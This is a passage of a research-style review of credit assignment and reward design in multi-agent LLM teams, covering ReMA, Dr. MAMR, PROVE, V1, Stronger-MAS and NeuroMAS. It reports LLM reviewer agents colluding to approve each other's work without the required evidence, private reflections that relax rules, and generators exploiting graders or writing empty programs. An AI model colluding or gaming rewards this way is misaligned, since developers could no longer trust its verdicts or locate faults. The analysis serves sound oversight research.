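The term "lazy agent" comes from earlier work on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained pairs of agents on a joint reward in small two-dimensional mazes. When one central learner controlled both, the result could be one active agent and one lazy one. They argue that once the first agent has learned something useful, the second agent's experiments get in its way and lower the team's reward, so training discourages the second agent from experimenting. In their example, two football players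 learn from the number of goals their team scores. The weaker player's shots usually turn out worse, so that player learns not to shoot.

The reasoner in ReMA could go silent even without any division by turns, because when the planner has already found the right answer, recalculating it can only confirm it or spoil it. Holmström's theorem is not needed to explain the silence, since each agent receives the full reward.

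Sunehag and colleagues addressed the problem by learning a separate value for each agent's actions, with the values adding up to the team's value. They also recommended shared weights, which make agents behave similarly in similar situations. But role labels, such as ReMA's prompts, weaken this protection because they let the same weights produce different behaviour for each role.

### Paying for influence and restarts

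The method of Zhang and colleagues, Dr. MAMR (Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right), removes the division by turns and adds two rewards. The first is for influence. For each step, it compares the probability of the next step that was actually written with and without the step in view:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(s_{t+1} \mid \text{full history}) - \log p(s_{t+1} \mid \text{history without } s_t).$$

The two terms appear in the opposite order in the paper, which would penalise influential steps. This is probably a mistake, since both agents' influence rose during training.

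A single run gives an unreliable estimate that depends on the exact wording, so Dr. MAMR averages $\Delta_t$ over steps with nearly the same meaning, including steps from other runs. If the reasoner points out the two Es in three runs, with influences of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, each of these steps gets 0.4. Zhang and colleagues call this average "Shapley-inspired". The Shapley rule averages a member's contribution over possible teams, but Dr. MAMR averages over similar messages.

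The second reward is for restarting. In longer conversations, the reasoner can be misled by its own earlier mistakes. Dr. MAMR lets it write a restart marker, discard its previous replies and begin again from the planner's instructions. To judge a restart, the method hides those replies and recalculates the probability of the final answer. The restart earns +1 if hiding them makes a right answer more likely or a wrong answer less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse. The advantage for each step becomes

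$$A^{\text{step}} = A + 0.1\,C + 0.1\,R,$$

where $A$ is the usual advantage from the final answer, $C$ the influence score and $R$ the restart score, all on standardised scales.

Across seven mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4%, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single model trained with GRPO. The order was the same for models with 3 and 14 billion parameters, so a ReMA team did worse than one trained model working alone. Zhang and colleagues then left out one part of Dr. MAMR at a time:

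| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| Division by turns kept | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| No influence reward | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| No restart reward | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |
| ReMA | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% |

Leaving out any part lowered all four scores, though the largest drop on AIME24 was two of 30 problems. Removing the influence reward lowered scores at least as much as keeping the division. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing the division reduces laziness without ending it, but the table reports accuracy, not blank replies or influence, so it can't show how much laziness remained. Dr. MAMR also learned to restart by training on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted errors and recoveries, and this extra training may explain part of its lead over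 ReMA.

A more obvious remedy is to grade every turn. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a model trained to grade steps in mathematical reasoning, but training collapsed after about 30 training steps. They suspect that the agents learned to exploit the grader. However, their equation adds the grade to the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a turn, not to the turn's reward. As written, the equation lets the grade affect only which updates the algorithm caps, so the experiment is weak evidence against grading turns.

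### Influence without useful work

Under Dr. MAMR the reasoner's influence rose steadily, but the training rewarded influence. Some rise would be expected even if the replies had not become more useful, because a wrong number stated confidently can change the next step as much as a right one.

Copying can also inflate the score. If the planner repeats the reasoner's last reply, hiding that reply makes the repetition much less likely, so the reasoner earns credit. Two agents that echo each other could both appear influential while making no progress. The reward for correct answers discourages this only if echoing leads the team to give fewer correct answers.

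The accuracy results are better evidence of useful work. Scores fell on all four tests without the influence reward, so at least some of the added influence probably helped. In Dr. MAMR's run on the ELLIPSE problem, the planner asked which letters repeat, and the reasoner found both pairs and calculated 1260. A more direct test of the reasoner's contribution would be to blank its replies in the trained team and measure how much accuracy falls, much as *PromptRL* tested its image generator without the prompt writer.

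### Blaming a reasoner that did not reason

The planner made the ELLIPSE error, though a developer who went by the agents' names would look for it in the reasoner's work. The reasoner never did the calculation and only repeated the planner's result. Correcting the planner's formula would very probably have led to the right answer, so the planner's mistake is the decisive error.

It is less clear whether the reasoner also failed in its role. Its prompt was to reason step by step following the given instruction, but the planner had given it a finished solution instead. Blame is easier to assign under the revised prompts, because the planner should have left the calculation to the reasoner, and the reasoner should not have sent a blank reply. A program can detect a blank reply without access to the right answer.

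The planner and the reasoner share the same weights. Those weights produced the planner's calculation, so the blank does not mean that the reasoner was unable to calculate. A developer also can't retrain only the reasoner, because any update to its behaviour changes the planner's weights too.

Agents can also swap jobs without either becoming idle. In another experiment with the one-turn version, Wan and colleagues rewarded the planner when the reasoner's answers to a question agreed with one another, whether or not they were right. The planner began to write out detailed solutions, often including the answer, and the reasoner began to check them. Phrases announcing a check became about 30 times as common as under the ordinary reward. If this team gives a wrong answer, the planner may well have made the calculation error and the reasoner failed to catch it, even though their prompts assign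 planning to the planner and calculation to the reasoner.

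## Two agents that approve each other's work

A developer who can't tell which component failed could add a checker that approves or rejects the others' work. After a failure, the developer could then see whether the checker had missed the error. The checker could be rewarded when its verdicts match whether the work turned out to be right, but this can teach it to approve work without examining it, and such approvals don't help the developer find the fault.

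### Why a supervisor may side with the worker

A supervisor on a salary may have no reason to watch closely, unlike the monitor that Alchian and Demsetz proposed. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, final version 1986) studies a principal, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many pieces are faulty, but can leave some out of the count.

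Without side deals, the principal can solve the problem by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, so that the supervisor gains nothing by lying, and cutting the worker's pay when the report is bad. With side deals, a worker who would lose 50 from a bad report can pay the supervisor 20 to keep quiet, and both gain. A bonus for every reported fault would not help, because the pair could make faulty pieces on purpose and split the bonus. Tirole concludes that the supervisor is useless in this example. The conclusion is weaker if the principal can also observe some result that depends on quality. Side deals need not involve money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations mostly sided with their workers.

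An incentive scheme is collusion-proof if the supervisor and the worker cannot gain from a side deal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) explains this condition in *Jean Tirole*, its background paper for his Nobel prize, using the example of a regulator that oversees a firm. The firm's costs are partly outside its manager's control, and the regulator sometimes finds proof that they are low. If hiding this proof is worth 50 to the firm, it will pay the regulator up to 50 for silence, so the government must pay the regulator more than 50 for revealing it. Alternatively, the government can weaken the firm's own incentives so that the firm gains less from secrecy.

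*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) analyses agents who evaluate one another's work. Its solution is to run the checks in one direction, so that no two agents' incentives depend on each other. It leaves collusion to future research, but suggests that higher-level agents may need incentives stronger than the largest bribe lower-level agents could offer.

Language models that check each other have this circular arrangement, and they may approve each other's work without bribes, because the official reward can itself favour mutual approval. Tirole's fixed wage doesn't solve this in training, because if every run earns the same reward, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the checker learns nothing.

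### A rule that the feedback contradicts

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) study a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). Two copies of a model play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as deciding whether a program has a bug. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's tool calls. A log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the messages in an episode can carry only about 1,000. The complete log never arrives, so the rules require both agents to reject every time.

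The reviewer's role is checkable, since a program can search the messages for the text of the log. The feedback scores something else. Let $v_A$ be agent A's verdict, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and let $y_B$ be 1 if agent B's work is correct and 0 if it is not. After each episode, both agents see the reward

$$R = 10\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v_A = y_B] + \mathbf{1}[v_B = y_A]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

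Suppose the partner's work is correct with probability $p$. Without the log, accepting earns $10p$ on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, so accepting earns more whenever $p > 1/2$. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues trained, solved 87% of its tasks before training. At that rate, accepting earns 8.7 on average and rejecting earns 1.3, and an agent that follows the rule usually reads afterwards that its verdict was wrong.

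One possible repair is an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting wrong work. Suppose a verdict earns +1 if it matches the outcome and −1 if it does not, except that accepting wrong work earns $-(1+\lambda)$. The average rewards are

$$\text{accept: } p - (1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p) - p.$$

Accepting pays more if $2p > (1-p)(2+\lambda)$. To prevent this, the penalty must be at least

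$$\lambda^* = \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

| Share of work that is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | about 11 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The problem gets worse as the partner improves, because a better partner makes fewer mistakes, so the penalty applies less often and must be larger to have the same effect. The right penalty size also changes during training and differs between tasks. Enormous penalties on rare mistakes also make the training signal very noisy.

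The formula describes the incentive, but models follow it to different degrees. On the same ten task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91.5% of its tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes, meaning that both copies accepted without the log. Gemma 4 31B solved 86.0% and colluded in only 14%. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved fewer tasks than either and colluded most often, in 85% of episodes.

An agent that accepts its partner's work without the log is also making the better guess about that work. But it makes the same guess about every piece of work, so the guess does not help find the faulty ones.

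### Collusion learned from memory

These models' weights had not been trained on the game. In the first episode, the Qwen agents always followed the rule. After each episode, an agent writes a private reflection, which stays in its memory. In trajectories that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. After a reflection that relaxed the rule, agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other reflections.

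In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested the role of memory, using a shorter message phase and three other models: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of 150 episodes per model. When pairs had started to collude and were then told that the reward had stopped, they still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, respectively. Wiping both agents' memories at the same point ended the collusion.

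Correcting an incentive does not quickly undo what agents have already learned from it. Cahyono also kept the reward but deducted 10 points for every acceptance without the log. Accepting then earned $10p - 10$ and rejecting $10 - 10p$, so rejecting earned more unless the partner was always right. Over the next four episodes, the pairs still colluded 66%, 100% and 98% of the time when the agents saw only a lower reward, with no explanation. When a message named the violation, the rates were 19%, 82% and 86%.

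These experiments complicate the question of blame. Judged by its role, a reviewer that accepts faulty work without seeing the log is at fault. But when Cahyono told colluding pairs that they could now send complete logs and then planted errors in one agent's work, the other agent accepted the faulty work in only 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models. The reviewers could do their job once the message limit no longer prevented it. Replacing one colluding agent instead would leave the limit in place, and collusion often formed again with the new agent while the reward continued.

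Luo and colleagues argue that training the weights on the same outcome reward would reinforce the habit. This follows from the incentive analysis, because such training makes higher-reward actions more likely. Their experiments do not test this claim, since they compare the method with untrained models and a version of it with one part removed, not with a model trained on outcomes.

### Paying for evidence

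PROVE (Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence) trains the weights with a different reward for each verdict:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 1 more than approving for any value of $p$, so there is no penalty to tune. A correct verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without it, so the agents have a reason to obtain logs when they can. During training, the agents still see the original feedback, and only the weight updates use the new reward.

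PROVE also replaces the single score for a run with a separate reward for each call to the model. A verdict receives its own reward from the table. A message receives the average of both agents' verdict rewards, since it may contain evidence one of the agents needs. A reflection receives the reward of the same agent's next verdict. Calls in which an agent solves its own task receive +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

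Suppose the second of four runs of the same tasks contains two acceptances without a log, and the others contain one each. A single score per run would be −2 for the second run and −1 for the others. GRPO would turn these into advantages of −1.73 and +0.58, so in three runs it would make an unsupported acceptance more likely. PROVE compares each verdict only with the verdict for the same episode in the other runs. If only the second run accepts in episode two, that acceptance gets −1.73 and the three rejections get +0.58. If all four runs accept in episode three, all four advantages are zero, so the method can correct a bad verdict only if at least one run avoids it.

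The reward for solving tasks matters because the worker and the reviewer share the same weights. Luo and colleagues trained one version without it and compared that version with the full method after four updates, over six episodes. The full method reduced collusion from 43.3% to 8.3% of episodes, and the agents solved 86.7% of their tasks. Without the task reward, collusion was 25.0% and the agents solved 80.8% of their tasks.

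### What the trained reviewers do

The full training used 192 runs of six episodes each. Luo and colleagues then tested the model on ten new task sequences, mostly over ten episodes:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| The same, in episodes 7 to 10 only | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, with the rule reworded (six episodes) | 51.7% | 0.0% |
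| One agent's acceptances without the log, beside an untrained partner | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| Acceptances once the full log has arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The fall in collusion is large, and it continued beyond the six episodes used in training. It also did not depend on a trained partner, since an untrained agent paired with a trained one still accepted without the log 69.0% of the time. The trained agent was therefore resisting collusion with a partner that had given in to it. Luo and colleagues found no detectable change in task success, though with ten sequences the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.0.

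One version of the game let agents send complete logs, to test for blanket rejection. The share of verdicts that accepted correct work with the log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, while acceptances without it fell from 47.5% to 33.0% of all verdicts. Part of that 33.0% comes from a strict check that requires a nearly exact copy of the log, so it does not recognise, for example, a complete log pasted with different escape characters.

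Trained reviewers seem better at catching errors, but the overall figures overstate the improvement. They rejected 70.4% of faulty work, compared with 25.0% before training. Most of those rejections happened where no log could be sent and the reviewers rejected nearly everything. Where logs could be sent, going by the published percentages, the untrained reviewers rejected 8 of 26 faulty pieces and the trained ones 13 of 28. Seven of the 15 faulty pieces that the trained reviewers let through came with a complete log.

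The reward helps to explain this, because it depends on the outcome again once the log has arrived. At $p = 0.87$, an agent that accepts every delivered log unread receives an average reward of $0.87 - 0.13 = 0.74$, out of a possible 1. Most of the available reward therefore comes from getting the log, and reading it adds much less. If developers planted errors in half of the training tasks, accepting logs unread would bring an average reward of zero.

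When assigning blame, a developer can interpret a trained reviewer's rejection clearly only if they also know whether the reviewer received the log. If the log was missing, the rejection indicates missing evidence rather than an error by the worker. That rejection is still more useful than an approval based on no evidence.

The trained agents rejected more often than the untrained ones, so they received the contradicting feedback more often. After reading that a rejection had been wrong, they wrote a reflection relaxing the rule in 32% of cases, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. After writing such a reflection, they accepted without the log in the next episode only 9% of the time, down from 72%. In the one remaining collusive episode, an agent had planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", which is close to the side deal in Tirole's model.

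PROVE needs a rule that states what evidence a verdict requires, and a way to check that evidence that the agents cannot influence. "Approve the code only after the tests pass" fits this description, but "approve the essay only if the argument is sound" does not, because judging the evidence is the difficult part. Luo and colleagues tested only one kind of game, so it is unclear whether an agent trained on one such rule would follow another.

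### Work that is easy to judge

A reward can also corrupt the work that the checker receives. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, train one language model both to write programs and to compare them. As the generator, it writes several solutions to a coding problem and earns 1 for each that passes all the tests and 0 for each that does not. As the verifier, it reads two of these solutions and gives each a score $v$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a correct solution and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the verifier earns

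$$r = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbf{1}\big[|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big]\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big).$$

The condition in brackets means that only scores within 0.2 of the truth earn anything. Singh and colleagues added it because the verifier otherwise learned to give every solution a middling score, which they call the Safe Bet Collapse. A score of 0.5 always earns 0.5 without the condition and nothing with it. Even without the condition, the middling score was safer but never better on average, since a verifier that is 70% sure a solution is correct would earn an average of 0.7 by scoring it 1.

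Singh and colleagues call the other failure the Empty Solution Loop. If the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the generator may begin to write empty or obviously wrong programs, because the verifier can earn almost its full reward by scoring them near 0. Training maximises the generator's reward plus a multiple of the verifier's. Suppose the multiple is 1, and on a hard problem genuine attempts succeed 10% of the time and the verifier judges them correctly 60% of the time. The average total reward is then $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$ for genuine attempts and $0 + 1 = 1$ for empty programs. A bonus for reported faults has the same weakness, since a worker and a supervisor can collect it by making faulty pieces and reporting them.

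It is less obvious how the loop develops, because the generator's own reward never favors an empty program. But when every solution to a problem fails, their advantages are all zero, so the generator's reward doesn't discourage empty programs on that problem either. The verifier's training most likely affects the generator through the weights the two roles share. A coder and a tester with separate local rewards would need similar protection if either could get a higher reward when the work is easy to judge.

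The remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution, so that two empty programs earn it no reward. With this rule and the 0.2 threshold, joint training raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three coding tests, compared with training the generator alone.

V1 still rewards verdicts for matching outcomes, so the incentive to check can weaken here too as more solutions are correct. If a share $c$ of the training pairs contains two correct solutions, a verifier that scores everything 1 earns $(1+c)/2$, or 0.9 when $c$ is 80%. Unlike the agents in the peer-verification game, however, this verifier always sees the work and can earn more by reading it. The remedy also has a drawback, because the verifier is never trained on pairs of wrong solutions. That matters little for picking the best of 16 attempts,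 but a developer investigating a failure may need a checker that can reject all of them.

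## Trained teams with and without assigned roles

V1 gave its generator and its verifier different jobs and different rewards. A developer can do the same for every component of a pipeline, or leave the jobs unassigned and let training on the final answer divide the work. Researchers have built a system of each kind, and both improved a great deal with training. It is harder to say whether an engineer could tell which component had failed, because specialisation can mean several things.

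### A reward for each role

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small teams on games, route planning, programming and mathematics. In the planning task, Plan-Path, a team of two must find a route through a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles. A tool agent writes a Python program that prints a list of moves. A planner reads the task, the program and its output, then adopts the moves or replaces them. The team has up to four turns.

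AT-GRPO adapts GRPO to teams. GRPO compares several outputs written in response to the same prompt, but in a team, the prompt for a later turn includes what the agents wrote earlier. If four runs start from the same grid, the planners soon see different programs and so are no longer answering the same prompt. AT-GRPO therefore samples four candidate outputs from the same point at each agent's turn, computes advantages within this group, and continues the run with the best candidate.

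Optimas also compared outputs that followed the same earlier steps, but judged them by the final result. AT-GRPO scores each candidate immediately, on the assumption that a candidate with a higher immediate score never has a worse chance of eventual success. The grouping itself seems to matter. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, ordinary GRPO lowered the score of a team of 8-billion-parameter models from 17.6% to 10.3%, while AT-GRPO raised it to 18.1%.

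The score for agent $i$ at turn $t$ adds a local reward for the agent's own job to a reward for the team:

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}}_t + r^{\text{loc}}_{t,i},$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in the experiments. On Plan-Path, the team earns 1 for reaching the goal and a smaller amount for getting closer. Most of the planner's local reward depends on whether its move lies on a shortest path. Most of the tool agent's depends on whether its moves avoid increasing the distance to the goal. In the programming teams, a coder earns more if its program passes more of the hidden tests, and a tester earns more if a program known to be correct passes the tests it wrote.

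These rewards need answer keys, such as a known shortest path, but they let a program score each agent separately. They don't always measure whether an agent did the job described in its prompt. The planner is prompted to verify the tool agent's work, but it gets full reward even if it ignores that work and finds the route itself.

### What happens when the agents change places

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of joint training with a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

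| Plan-Path team | Success |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 5% |
| Two untrained agents | 10% |
| Two agents trained separately, then combined | 16% |
| Two agents trained together | 96% |
| The same two agents with their weights swapped | 6% |
| Two agents trained together on one shared set of weights | 96% |

The researchers concluded from the dialogues that the tool agent had learned to write correct search algorithms, while the planner interpreted the output and corrected the list of moves. They do not report how often each agent did this.

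The jump from 16% to 96% shows that training in the team mattered. Agents trained alone had no experience of each other's work, so a planner had never had to judge a program. The jump doesn't show whether the agents developed habits only their own partner could understand. A developer could test this by pairing the tool agent from one training run with the planner from another.

Swapping the weights is a different test because it puts each model in the other's role. The fall to 6% shows that the two sets of weights are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show why. A model trained to write Python might fail as a planner because it can't judge routes, or merely because it writes Python instead of a list of moves.

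A team can also succeed without separate weights. In the last row of the table, the success rate is just as high even though both roles use the same weights and differ only in their prompts, so swapping the weights would change nothing. On other tasks, the better choice varied. Separate weights did better on the programming test LiveCodeBench (24.0% vs. 20.9%), while shared weights did better on the mathematics test OlympiadBench (39.6% vs. 35.2%). The researchers suggest that shared weights help when the jobs overlap, such as when both agents solve the same mathematics problem.

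Most of the success on Plan-Path doesn't depend on scoring each agent's job, either. In a test with the 8-billion-parameter model, success fell from 93% to 89% when the team reward recorded only success or failure and the local reward checked only the format of each output. The comparison covers only accuracy, so the agents may have divided the work differently without the detailed rewards.

### A team without job descriptions

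*NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) arranges language models in layers, like the units of a neural network. In the five-node version, two first-layer nodes send messages to two second-layer nodes, which send messages to an output node that gives the answer. Every node also sees the original question. Each node's prompt specifies its position and the format for its messages, but not a role such as planning, solving or checking.

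All nodes run on the same frozen model, which in most experiments is the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Each node has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen ones. After a run, every node receives the same reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and updates its adapter with REINFORCE. The table compares the results with a single trained model and with MALT, a trained team with the assigned roles of generator, verifier and refiner.

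| Accuracy | ARC (science) | Navigate | Algebra | Physics | Medicine | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 24.5% | 40.5% | 22.0% | 17.6% | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| One trained model | 46.0% | 42.0% | 29.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 17.7% |
| MALT | 53.5% | 43.0% | 35.0% | 31.4% | 38.0% | 29.3% |
| NeuroMAS, 3 nodes | 56.5% | 45.5% | 39.0% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 30.5% |
| NeuroMAS, 7 nodes | 53.5% | 51.0% | 42.0% | 39.2% | 43.5% | 31.7% |

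The three-node team did better than the single model on every test, although both had the same number of trainable weights. It also did better than MALT, sometimes only slightly, so assigned roles were not necessary for a good score.

The team makes three model calls and the single model makes one, so Lu and colleagues had the single model answer each algebra question three times and took the most common answer. It scored 37%, close to the team's 39%. With seven calls each, the single model scored 32% and the team scored 42%.

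Other results are less convincing. The best score on Navigate was 51%, about what guessing would achieve on its yes-or-no questions. Most of the paper's evidence that large teams should be grown from smaller trained ones comes from this test. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three-node team solved five of 33 recent competition problems, two more than the single trained model.

### Looking for specialised nodes

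To find out whether the nodes had specialised, Lu and colleagues measured where each adapter changes the model's behavior. They gave the model the same input with and without the adapter and compared its probabilities for the next token, $p$ and $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Zhang and colleagues applied to ReMA, and compares each set of probabilities with their average $a$:

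$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, a) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, a), \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

It is zero if the adapter changes nothing and can't exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms. Lu and colleagues tested adapters from a five-node team on inputs of the kind that each position receives:

| Adapter from | First-layer input | Second-layer input | Output-node input |
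|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.0374 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| Second layer | 0.0003 | 0.0045 | 0.0007 |

Each adapter has its largest effect on the kind of input it received in training. Lu and colleagues take this as support for specialised roles. But each adapter trained on only one kind of input, so a similar pattern could appear even if both had learned the same habit, such as stating an answer sooner. The test compares each adapter with the untrained model, not with the other adapter. It also doesn't show whether the two nodes within a layer differ.

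The paper also includes messages from three runs, all selected from those with correct final answers. In one run, the question was about the mass of a mixture of 25 grams of salt and 1,000 grams of water. Both first-layer nodes listed the four options and chose 975 grams. Both second-layer nodes chose 1,025 grams, one of them after adding the two masses, and the output node gave the same answer. In another run, the question was about a young sea animal whose parents each had eight arms. One first-layer node added the parents' arms to get 16, the other answered 8, and both second-layer nodes chose 8.

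Lu and colleagues describe the second-layer nodes as correcting and filtering the first-layer messages. These nodes may do that, but they also read the question and may have answered it without using the messages. Comparing their answers with and without the messages would help show whether they used them.

Suppose the team had answered 975 grams. An engineer could read the plain-English messages, check the arithmetic, and see that both first-layer nodes had given a wrong answer. But nobody had assigned those nodes the job of answering. If their job was to lay out the options for later nodes, they did it. The engineer would therefore have no standard for saying that they failed in their role.

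### Different, non-interchangeable and checkable

Two components are different if they behave differently. They are non-interchangeable if exchanging them makes the system worse. Neither property gives a component a checkable role, which requires a standard for its own output. Three invented pairs show that the three properties can occur separately:

| Invented pair | Different | Weights non-interchangeable | Checkable roles |
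|---|---|---|---|
| Two fact-finders with different writing styles and equal accuracy | Yes | No | Yes |
| A coder and a tester running on the same weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| A planner and a solver that communicate in a private shorthand | Yes | Yes | Not the planner's |

The fact-finders' different styles have no effect on the system's performance. The coder and the tester behave differently because their prompts differ, and an engineer can check both the program and the tests. The planner and the solver need to stay in their positions, but the engineer has no standard for judging the shorthand.

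The divergence test gives only indirect evidence that the adapters differ, since it shows that training changed each adapter's behavior mainly in its own position. The swap test shows that the two Plan-Path agents are not interchangeable. Neither test shows that an agent has a checkable role. The Plan-Path agents have partly checkable roles because Zhao and colleagues wrote a standard for each agent, and those standards would exist even if swapping the weights had done no harm.

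Components with checkable roles also don't always perform them. In the module networks, experts could say what `find[dogs]` should select, but the modules' outputs often matched their intended roles poorly. To assign blame, an engineer needs both a standard for each component and a record of how well the component met it.

### Cleaners and eaters

Readable roles can still emerge when none are assigned. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained seven agents to play Cleanup, a game in which apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river stays clean enough. Each agent has its own adapter on a frozen 4-billion-parameter model. All agents receive the same reward, the number of apples the team eats, and cleaning earns nothing directly.

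The untrained team ate no apples, and the trained team ate about 93 per episode. Three agents had become eaters, three had become cleaners that ate nothing, and one hardly moved. No prompt had mentioned these roles. Mao and Perrault checked the roles in only one training run, so it is unclear how often the same division appears.

When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team ate 0.1 apples per episode. The adapter sometimes learned to clean and sometimes to eat, but it couldn't retain both behaviors. But on Plan-Path, one set of weights performed two roles well, probably because the prompts specified the role. Separate weights seem to matter more when the prompts don't distinguish the roles.

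The cleaners' role is easy to check because a program can count how much dirt they remove. But the game supplied the categories by having agents choose each action from a menu, with entries such as eating an apple or cleaning dirt, so an observer could identify a role by counting choices. In another version, agents with separate adapters wrote their own descriptions of actions and ate about 60 apples per episode without developing stable roles. An agent that writes free text to another agent doesn't choose from a menu, so an observer would have to decide what to count.

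The same method produced a very different team in Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents. In a kitchen where either agent can make soup alone, the pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode. One agent did most of the work, and the other chose to wait 72% of the time. In a kitchen where neither agent can finish a soup without the other, the pair delivered 7.6 soups per episode, so the team reward was similar in both kitchens.

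When each agent ran alone in the first kitchen, one delivered 4 soups and the other 2, but neither delivered any in the second. The waiting agent could therefore deliver soups by itself in the first kitchen. It may also have contributed more than its waiting suggests, because even the better agent delivered fewer soups alone than the pair did together. Alternatively, the agents may have done worse alone because they had always trained with a partner.

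### Roles that stayed empty

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) assigned the labels planner, executor and critic but left the role prompts blank. An automatic search then tried to improve the prompts while the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model stayed fixed. The task was ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text.

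The search produced about 420 characters of useful instructions for the executor, such as opening a closed container before taking something from it, but left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. The team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and a single agent with an improved prompt completed 75.4%, but the team made 1.8 times as many model calls. Dylan and colleagues conclude that a planner and a critic running on the same model had no distinct job to learn.

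The search barely tested this possibility. It gave the team and the single agent the same total number of model calls, but the team used more calls per task. As a result, the model proposed new prompts only three times for the team, compared with eight times for the single agent.

The planner and critic also still ran with default behavior when their prompts were empty, and the executor read what they wrote. According to the abstract, they did not change the executor's decision, but the paper's measurements contradict this. The planner's text changed the executor's action in 14% of the cases where the planner ran, and the critic's did so in 41%. When the system had no planner and the search could change only the critic's prompt, it completed 75.4% of tasks, compared with 65.7% for the original executor alone. The critic may therefore have been useful even though the search gave it no written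 role.

### One prohibition in the planner's prompt

Roles written into prompts can change what agents do without improving the first answer. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied a planner, an executor and a reviewer that solve competition mathematics problems. They varied the prompts of three larger open models without training any weights. One team had ordinary role prompts. In the other, all three agents received the same general prompt asking each for its current best answer.

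Yang and colleagues consider the roles collapsed if all three agents state a final answer in the first round. For every model, this happened in at most 12% of first rounds with role prompts and in at least 84.6% without them. Most of the change came from the planner, since the executor gives an answer with or without role prompts. The researchers conclude that the division of labour depends on a single rule that forbids the planner from stating a final answer.

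That explanation fits ReMA, whose multi-turn planner had no such prohibition and could solve the whole problem itself. But Yang and colleagues removed all the role instructions together and also asked every agent for an answer, so they did not isolate the effect of the prohibition. Deleting only the sentence stating the prohibition would test their conclusion more directly.

Removing the roles did not make the first submitted answers less accurate, and for one model accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. A developer who looked only at these scores would not notice that the planner had started doing the executor's job.

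In another version, a fixed format gave the planner no field for an answer, and it never stated one. A model judging the transcripts still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of first rounds. The planner could do all the calculations and leave out only the final answer. A rule about message format is easy to check, but it covers only part of what it means to plan.

The role prompts also affected who decided when to ask for help. An outside evaluator checked an answer only after the reviewer approved it, and returned a hint if the answer was wrong. The reviewer often withheld approval, so the team received fewer hints. With Gemma 4, the team with roles corrected 22% of its failed first answers, compared with 61% for the team without roles. On a subset of 400 problems, sending every answer to the evaluator while keeping the role prompts raised the correction rate from 20% to 61%.

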